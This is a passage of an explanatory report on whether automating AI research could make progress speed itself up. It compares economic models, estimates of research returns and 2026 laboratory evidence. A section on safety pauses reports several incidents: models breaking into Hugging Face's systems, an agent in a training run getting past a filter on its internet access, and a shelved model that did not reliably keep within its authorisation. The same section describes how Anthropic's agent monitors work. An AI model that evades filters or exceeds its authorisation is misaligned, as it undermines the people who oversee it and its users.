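With the smaller AI workforce, automating the last 5% of tasks adds nothing, because AI labour is already so scarce that some of the staff are helping with tasks that AI could do. With the larger one, AI labour is abundant, and automating the last 5% more than triples research effort.

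For progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed human staff, both of these conditions must hold:

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

When the level of AI technology, A, rises by 1%, AI's efficiency rises by η% and the human-only share of tasks falls by μ%. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ. With the earlier values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and with σ = 0.5, each doubling of A has to make AI at least 59% more efficient and reduce the human-only share by at least 21%. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), the required reduction would be 37%.

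These conditions can hold even if AI never takes over the last task. The human share only has to shrink fast enough, as in the example of inventors and steps. If AI took over every task, the capability condition would no longer apply, and the efficiency condition would become the familiar requirement that r exceed 1.

Tadepalli pools four estimates and finds that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. He estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Together, these rates imply 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort, barely above the threshold of 1.

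No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the variation in length of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more compute, which wouldn't grow in a software explosion. On these figures, software progress alone reduces the human-only share by about 69% a year. That gives capability a return of 3.45, far above the same threshold of 1.

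Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varies the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. He stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of cases, so he considers it the more likely bottleneck. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than everything else combined.

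The efficiency result is still fragile. As Tadepalli acknowledges, it compares growth rates from different periods. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while his main estimate of efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025 and two of the other efficiency estimates go back to 2012. One of the four pooled estimates, from Gundlach and colleagues, includes only the improvements that work equally well at every scale, which amount to about 9% a year. The calculation also measures research effort by the number of staff, although the compute for experiments was also growing quickly. If that compute produced part of the measured progress, the estimates of both returns are too high, and even a small correction could overturn the efficiency result.

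### Whether the human share can shrink fast enough

The historical record implies much slower automation than the time horizons do. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry, while Tadepalli estimates 69% for AI research. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies largely to weak links. For AI research, the speed of automation matters more than the elasticity. Putting Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 into Tadepalli's formula lowers the return on capability from 3.45 to 1.9, which is still enough for acceleration. If AI took over only 4.2% of the remaining tasks a year while research effort kept more than doubling, the return would be about 0.1.

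Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues for the faster speed, on the grounds that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that AI has become general enough to break the historical trend. The industry data behind that trend end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and thinks this prediction accounts for nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti.

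That forecast may well be too optimistic about robots, but AI research hardly needs them. The tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through the night. None of these would hold up AI research, so it could be automated rapidly even if the wider economy is automated slowly.

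The best reply is that research has weak links of its own. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. How well a model chooses problems is also hard to measure. Developers can reward a model thousands of times a day for writing programs that pass tests, but they have no such test for a choice of research direction, and even in hindsight nobody knows what the alternatives would have produced. Developers might therefore automate such choices last, when each remaining task matters most.

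Time horizons could miss this problem entirely because they rank tasks by how long a person takes. A research director may need only an hour to choose between two projects, yet an AI system that can complete a programming task that takes a person a month might still choose worse than the director. METR's tasks also have results that somebody can score, so the estimate of how quickly the human share is falling leaves out tasks that are hard to score.

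Tadepalli's result would hold even if his capability estimate were much too high. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining work, but with his other central values, the return stays above 1 as long as that share is at least 23%. Hard-to-measure tasks would overturn the result only if they slowed automation a great deal or stopped it at some point.

AI might also compensate for poor judgement by trying more projects. If a laboratory's AI researchers choose good projects half as often as its best people do, the laboratory could pursue twice as many, which would make human judgement less essential. But every extra project needs experiments, so this works only if the laboratory has spare chips. Otherwise, removing the bottleneck on human judgement worsens the shortage of compute for experiments.

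To find the remaining weak links, an analyst can record where finished AI work waits for a person. Counting the hours people spend on each task isn't enough, because a decision that takes 1% of staff time may hold up every project. The analyst should also ask whether a second person could share the decision, since that determines which column of the first table applies. If choosing problems is 1% of the work, always stays with people and can't be shared more widely, research effort can still rise 100-fold. With λ = 0.6, progress would be about 16 times as fast at first, before growing difficulty slowed it.

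## Combining the constraints: when progress would speed itself up

Progress keeps accelerating only if better software raises research effort enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The research equation gives the size of the increase needed.

### Deriving the threshold

When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort rises in proportion to software quality, the equation gives

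growth rate ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The first factor comes from the larger workforce and the second from the growing difficulty. Every doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1.

In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If the first takes a month, an endless series of doublings would take 1/(1 − 0.87) months, or about 7.7. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit.

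Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold without algebra in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, their 2025 report for Forethought. They imagine AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, which one researcher writes in two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and if each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. The dividing line is four papers, twice as many as before, because the workforce has doubled too.

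The value of r shows whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. Eth and Davidson's examples ignore crowding, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the whole series, including all later doublings, takes less than three months. If λ is 0.5 instead, the second and third doublings take 24 and 19 days, and the whole series takes nearly five months.

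Progress can also be fast below the threshold. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to the recent yearly gain in leading AI systems from hardware and software together.

### When research effort stops keeping up

The calculations so far assume that research effort rises in step with software. A shortage of experiments, tasks that only people can do, or Trammell's ceiling on coordination could each keep effort from rising that fast. The table shows what happens if research effort can't exceed 32 times its starting level, the cap that the CES formula gives for ρ = −0.2 with equal weights. The first doubling takes a month in the two uncapped cases, and λ is 0.6 throughout.

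| Doublings of software quality | r = 1.5, no cap | r = 1.5, effort capped at 32 times | r = 0.75, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 months | 3.9 months | 6.7 months |
| 10 | 5.8 months | 9.7 months | 20 months |
| 20 | 7.2 months | 10.5 years | 8.4 years |
| 40 | 7.7 months | 2,600 years | 143 years |

The cap makes no difference for the first five doublings, by which time the growth rate has doubled. After that, each doubling takes 32% longer than the one before. By the twentieth doubling, the capped explosion has fallen behind the case that never accelerated. An observer who saw only the first four months could not tell whether a cap was coming.

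A real shortage would probably take effect gradually. In the CES formula, the percentage that 1% more labour adds to research effort, called labour's share here, falls as labour becomes abundant. If better software adds AI researchers but no experiments, the growth rate rises only while

λ · (labour's share) > β

or, equivalently, while labour's share is above 1/r. With r at 1.5, labour's share has to be above two thirds. If labour starts with a weight of 0.9, acceleration continues until software has improved about 1,800-fold with ρ = −0.2, but only 20-fold with ρ = −0.5 and 4.5-fold with ρ = −1. If labour and compute start with equal weights, acceleration never begins. And if labour's share is only a third, about the share of salaries in the cost of training a model, r has to exceed 3. Davidson's argument that better software also makes experiments cheaper is therefore essential to the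 case for a software explosion, unless r is well above 1.

### Inferring r from past progress

Nobody can yet observe r in a fully automated laboratory, so researchers infer it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields. Epoch AI made all of them except the last, usually measuring effort by the number of researchers.

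| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (testing whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson made the last estimate themselves and don't want readers to rely on it much. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, a quarter as fast. They consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields to advanced AI, and mention a preliminary analysis in which r was at least as high for language models.

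They then adjust these figures upwards. Better training algorithms multiply the gains from fine-tuning and from running models faster, which might double r. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency gains might double it again. That gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 for a software explosion, because past researchers got more computing power every year and automated researchers would not.

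The threshold of 1 lies inside that range, and the upward adjustments determine whether the estimate exceeds it. Eth and Davidson halve their best guess, and doing the same to the unadjusted image-recognition estimate of 1.4 would give 0.7. Their reasons for adjusting the estimate upwards are sensible, but nobody has measured how large the adjustments should be.

Because r must eventually fall, Eth and Davidson think an explosion is more likely the sooner AI can do all the research. They also suggest that people might hold progress close to the threshold by restricting research when progress seemed too fast and lifting the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

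### Problems with the inference

The most serious problem, the one that weakens Tadepalli's estimates, is that computing power grew along with staff. Suppose efficiency grew 60% a year and staff grew 30%, so r appears to be 2. If experiment compute grew 100% a year and mattered as much as staff, total research effort grew 65% a year and r was only 0.92. A drop this large could overturn most of the estimates in the table.

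Epoch's image-recognition estimate also measures the compute needed to *train* a system, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can use depends on the compute needed to *run* each one. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this difference but point out that a laboratory can use the compute it saves on training to build a larger and more capable model.

Algorithmic progress is also measured indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually estimate it as the gain in capability that growth in training compute can't explain. Economists measure productivity in a similar way, as the growth in output left over after counting workers and machines. Researchers using this method can therefore mistake the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found for purely algorithmic ones. They can also include gains from better training data, some of which, such as the benefit of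 filtering out poor text, may be available only once.

An estimate of r can also be too low if the growth of effort has recently sped up. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives r only if both rates have been steady for some time. Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that r is 1.5, and suppose effort has long grown at 70% a year and efficiency at 105%. If the growth rate of effort jumps to 110%, the growth rate of efficiency takes years to catch up. An analyst who divides 105 by 110 in the meantime gets 0.95 and wrongly concludes that an explosion is impossible.

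This could substantially affect estimates that use data from 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that growth has greatly increased research effort, the resulting improvements may not yet show up in the measured efficiency of algorithms.

### Multiplying the links in a loop

The estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to speed itself up. They diagram AI development as quantities connected by arrows. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity it points to when the quantity it starts from rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one low elasticity weakens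 the whole loop.

In the main loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1 because algorithms were improving about threefold a year while laboratories' staff and experiment compute also grew about threefold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past models, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With r at 1, reaching the threshold requires a 4.5-point gain to double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching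 to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

They roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% a point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by April 2026 staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises research effort by about 0.56%. With r at 1, the loop has a strength of 0.56, a little over half of what is needed for progress to speed itself up.

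Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback can't yet sustain an acceleration, but that it is getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People often misjudge their own productivity. Labour is also only one input to research, so a fourfold gain in it raises total research effort by less. The comparison is also loose, because staff reported the gain from using Mythos Preview, while the calculation uses a different model's ECI score.

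The response today could, however, be much stronger than the average over 16 points. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 17% a point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has probably been rising, so an estimate that starts in early 2025 may understate the current response.

The result is also sensitive to r. They list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the table shows how each would change the threshold if research effort still grew threefold a year.

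| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Basis of the estimate | Implied r | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training run, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Main training run, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Main training run, used in the calibration | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All software improvements | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All software improvements | 2.1 | 7% |

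If algorithms improve tenfold a year, 9% is already enough. A laboratory's records of the compute it used for each model since 2024 would narrow this range, and Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish them.

They also suggest estimating the response from budgets instead of asking staff how productive they feel. The response equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the percentage increase in copies that one ECI point is worth. Data from 2023 suggest that one point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. At the upper figure, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At the lower figure, even the whole budget would barely be enough. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the real share, and the 2023 figures may be a poor guide to models that now work for hours without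 help.

A loop that passes the threshold might accelerate only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the economy. AI could become extremely good at optimisation, programming and parts of mathematics, where it can check its own results, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. Progress in algorithms would then be speeding itself up, but businesses might see little of it. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system could still discover something that also improves the broad capabilities, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

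### Feedback across several sectors

Outside a software explosion, the stock of chips can grow, and more capable AI brings in money to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration because they expect it to be slower. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues make it central to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They model research as an innovation network, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. Their model also has a second, economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

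Suppose there are two sectors, software and chips. A 1% improvement in either raises the pace of progress by 0.7% in its own sector and by 0.4% in the other. Neither sector could accelerate alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth in both accelerates. If the effect on the other sector were 0.25% instead of 0.4%, the total would be 0.95% and growth would slow down. For a larger network, economists put all these effects in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which corresponds to the 1.1 here. Growth becomes explosive if the eigenvalue exceeds 1.

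The same mathematics applies to competing laboratories. Burtsev shows that an industry can pass the threshold even if every laboratory in it falls short, as long as enough improvements spread between them through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration that depends on its rivals. Burtsev also warns that a loop just above the threshold starts so gradually that it is hard to tell apart from ordinary fast progress.

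In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with just 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. Surprisingly, this suggests that an explosion doesn't require automating most of the economy.

The result depends on several conditions. AI has to do *all* software research, where the tasks hardest to automate may remain. The links between sectors have to stay strong as technology advances, but the shortages in the capped example weaken them. Higher output also has to lead to more research. Investors' expectations currently finance AI laboratories more than revenue does, so that money could run out before the wider economy had grown much. Construction is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a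 report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Building chip factories and data centres could also take up much of the six years.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an intelligence explosion as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but they don't show that it will. Their finding agrees with Tadepalli's condition for capability, which allows people to always do some of the work, as long as their share keeps shrinking.

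### Separating judgement from experiments

The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in 2025, instead calculates research effort by multiplying experiment throughput (how many experiments a laboratory can complete) by research taste (how much the laboratory learns from each one because it chose and interpreted it well). Throughput depends on both coding labour and experiment compute, so if AI automates the coding, compute soon becomes the limit. Better research taste has no such limit in the formula, because it raises the value of every experiment.

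This matters most when the number of experiments has stopped growing. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies the value of the average experiment by 2^θ. The crowding penalty doesn't apply to better judgement, so the growth rate varies as A^(θ−β), and progress accelerates if θ is above β. With β = 0.4, each doubling of software has to make the average experiment at least 32% more valuable for progress to accelerate. An AI that chose experiments as well as the best human researcher but never got any better would give a single large boost and no lasting acceleration.

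The distinction is useful because most other models don't treat judgement separately, although it may be the best way around a shortage of chips. But as with choosing research directions, judgement is hard to measure.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Constraints it includes | What it omits or assumes away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Growing difficulty, with a rough allowance for scarce experiments | Human-only tasks and crowding; hardware is fixed | An explosion is fairly likely, with r between 0.5 and 2 |
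| Tadepalli | Growing difficulty, crowding and human-only tasks | Compute for experiments | Both conditions hold in 49% of cases |
| Cunningham and colleagues, calibration | Growing difficulty, and the limits on how much AI now helps research | Training delays and economic feedback | The loop is too weak now but strengthening |
| Burtsev | Growing difficulty, delays and exchange between laboratories | Measured values; the scenarios are illustrative | A threshold, but no forecast |
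| Davidson and colleagues | Growing difficulty in several sectors, and human-only tasks | Human-only tasks in software research, in the six-year simulation | A singularity within six years |
| AI Futures Model | Growing difficulty, coding labour, experiment compute and judgement | Feedback from the wider economy | Depends on how fast judgement improves |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates describe different stages of automation, so they can both be right. Eth and Davidson assume that AI already does all the research, so making software 1% more efficient raises research effort by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the present response at about 0.56%, because people still do much of the work and AI speeds up only part of it. If r is 1.5, progress accelerates once the response exceeds 0.67%, which could happen well before full automation. If r is 1, even full automation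 would bring only steady exponential progress.

A deeper disagreement is about how to treat experiments. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out, and Eth and Davidson allow for its scarcity by roughly halving r. A sceptic who thinks that better software doesn't reduce the compute needed for useful experiments would instead apply labour's share, and could accept an r of 1.5 and still expect no explosion. More precise estimates of r from past data won't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what happens when labour grows but the stock of chips doesn't, a situation laboratories have never been in.

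## Checking which constraints hold AI laboratories back now

By 2026 several AI laboratories had automated enough of their work to show where it is delayed, though none has yet run millions of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

### The work that has sped up

Writing code has changed the most. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

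Some of the extra code also went into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. Staff had presumably put such jobs off because other work mattered more, so eight times the code brings much less than eight times the value.

The staff survey behind the fourfold productivity gain in the earlier calibration avoids part of this problem. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic, too, expects the true gain was somewhat lower than the median answer.

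In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company built it. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role in it on a six-level scale from Epoch AI.

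In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines leading as when Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large portions under close direction. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

The index measures who does the work, but not how much faster the work gets done. Suppose all tasks originally took equal time and nobody moved between them. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest went no faster, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of another 64%, it would go 2.4 times as fast. The index is consistent with either speedup. It also relies on Claude to judge Claude, although the rise since February is too large for small rating errors to explain.

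OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared in the same month, claimed that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

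That share excludes failed tasks. If, for illustration, 60 of every 100 such tasks succeeded, agents would have finished fewer than 30 of the 100 without help. Such agents save a researcher a good deal of time, but there is still a fair chance that they will need help if left to run a project overnight.

### Review and release

Anthropic names human code review as a new bottleneck and calls it a sign of Amdahl's law. Its staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Anthropic doesn't say whether people, chips or management attention runs out first, and each shortage would need a different remedy.

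Evidence from the wider software industry points the same way. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Those first two figures fit Amdahl's formula if coding was about 36% of the work behind a release, in which case even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough because 180% is the top of a range, and the typical increase in coding may have been smaller.

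The study provides little evidence about how large the effect is in AI research. A company may hold back a release for marketing reasons, and downloads depend on what customers want, but a researcher who needs a script for one experiment can run it the same afternoon. In AI research too, faster coding probably shifts the delay to whatever comes after it.

He and colleagues, who studied 802 developers, also identify human review as the limit. Their result applies more directly to the shared code that runs a laboratory's training and products, where one bad change can disrupt everybody's work, than to experimental code, which researchers may use once and throw away. Review might therefore slow a laboratory's products and infrastructure more than its search for better algorithms.

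Laboratories can automate some of the checking too. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged, and the company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. This is useful because good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviews would still have missed the other two thirds. How long review remains a bottleneck depends on how fast the share of bugs caught rises and how many errors a laboratory will accept.

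### Judging what is worth doing

Kirgis and colleagues tested the part of research that coding figures don't measure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had much the same outcome.

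Of the outside studies, this one comes closest to measuring AI research itself, but it covers only two projects, and the judges had their own views on how to answer the questions. It can show that competent engineering isn't enough to produce research that experts accept, but not how often agents fail.

Anthropic got a very different result in April 2026 on a problem with a numerical score. The task was to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and the score was the share of the possible improvement recovered. Two people recovered 23% in about a week, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97% using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

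The most natural explanation is that agents do very well when they can measure their own progress and much worse when experts have to judge success. The two trials don't prove this, because they also differed in their problems, models and budgets. But it is consistent with the earlier argument that developers will automate hard-to-measure tasks last.

AI models' research judgement is improving on at least one narrow test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestions of the best November 2025 model better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only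 about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher about 42% of the time. A laboratory that always followed its suggestions would therefore probably do worse than one that let researchers decide, though a researcher who asked it for a second opinion might benefit.

### Whether progress as a whole is faster

Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that a doubling would take a productivity uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. If staff are right that AI made them four times as productive, that means an uplift of about 40-fold. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considers this far too high and guesses that progress would double once staff worked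 about five times as fast. It reads the AI Futures Model as implying a figure of around eight.

These numbers are closer together than they seem. The table shows how much a fourfold uplift would speed up progress in each case. One column assumes Amdahl's law, and the other assumes that each doubling of uplift multiplies the pace by the same amount.

| Uplift needed to double progress | Pace with fourfold uplift, Amdahl's law | Pace with fourfold uplift, constant returns per doubling |
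|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 8-fold | 1.75 times | 1.6 times |
| 40-fold | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Progress speeds up in all six cases, but by less than a factor of two, so the absence of a doubling can't show who is right. The difference would matter much more later. Under Amdahl's law, unlimited uplift would make progress 2.7 times as fast in the top row and about twice as fast in the bottom row.

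Capability scores from the same period are hard to interpret. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's analysis of its own models on the ECI, the index that combines many benchmarks. If the trend changed at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed one model later, growth rose 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, accounts for most of the jump in both estimates. One unusually good model can't establish a lasting change of pace, and if it was also much larger than its predecessors, compute would explain some of the gain.

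Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads the laboratories' own charts and finds that OpenAI's results on real research tasks are flat. Chan and colleagues similarly note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. A flat score on hard tasks doesn't rule out faster progress elsewhere, but these tasks are closer to what a laboratory needs than most benchmarks are.

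The latest evidence comes from METR, an outside evaluator that examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to company data, staff and the scores of unreleased models. Globaia, an educational website, summarises METR's finding as progress on well-specified tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. This need not contradict Anthropic's earlier conclusion, since it is more recent and covers the kind of task AI does best. More chips or staff could also have contributed to the faster pace. If later measurements confirm the doubling and show that AI caused it, they would support Redwood Research's guess over Anthropic's conclusion.

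Chan and colleagues judge that the gains haven't yet reached the level at which progress would speed itself up, though newer systems are probably getting close. They rely on a calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the feedback is a little over half as strong as required.

### Chips and data

Nobody has published how long experiments wait for chips at a leading laboratory, but indirect signs suggest compute is scarce. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them. The estimate covers running models for all purposes, not research experiments. But customers, AI researchers and experiments compete for many of the same chips, and shortages of memory and power limit how quickly anyone can add more.

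In August, about 30,000 of Anthropic's agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. The company employs far fewer researchers, yet its progress hasn't sped up in proportion to the number of agents. The agents may be duplicating one another's work or waiting for people or experiments, or they may be less capable than people. It isn't possible to distinguish these explanations from the published figures.

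Training data could become a constraint in some fields before others. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this limit with reinforcement learning. The approach suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change some training code and see whether the model learns faster. It is less suited to biology, where a laboratory may have to wait weeks for a noisy result.

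### Pauses for safety and security

For parts of August and September 2026, pauses in training, rather than coding or chips, limited how fast OpenAI and Anthropic could progress. Shirin Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments.

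A larger pause came after 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

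During these weeks, more AI researchers or chips would not have brought the paused runs forward unless they helped build the missing safeguards. Safety and security work was therefore the binding constraint on those runs, as this report defines the term. Other research could continue, so the laboratories lost less than two weeks of overall progress.

Such pauses hold up more progress as research speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a two-week pause would hold up work that now takes 20 weeks. If a laboratory had to stop for two weeks in every stretch of work that now takes half a year, its research could never go more than 13 times as fast as today, however quickly it did everything else. Better safety research could shorten the pauses or make them rarer. A laboratory could also choose to skip them, which it can't do with the time a training run takes.

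Routine monitoring, by contrast, seems to take little time. A monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it blocked some 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people look at only the 50 or so most urgent. Oversight on this scale can keep up with the agents because it involves so little human review, but its effectiveness then depends on how much the automated monitors miss.

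OpenAI has admitted that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026). If it holds back for that reason, safety concerns could limit automation well before AI runs out of tasks it can do.

### What would show the constraint

Better data may not end the argument. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. The participants, who included researchers from leading AI companies, tended to talk past each other because they had four different pictures of automation in mind:

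- AI takes over a growing share of research, and the gains compound into an explosion.
- AI takes over a growing share, but each round of research yields too little and progress levels off.
- AI speeds up some tasks while others, such as planning whole research programmes, hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law.
- Automation keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so progress may be very fast but people stay essential.

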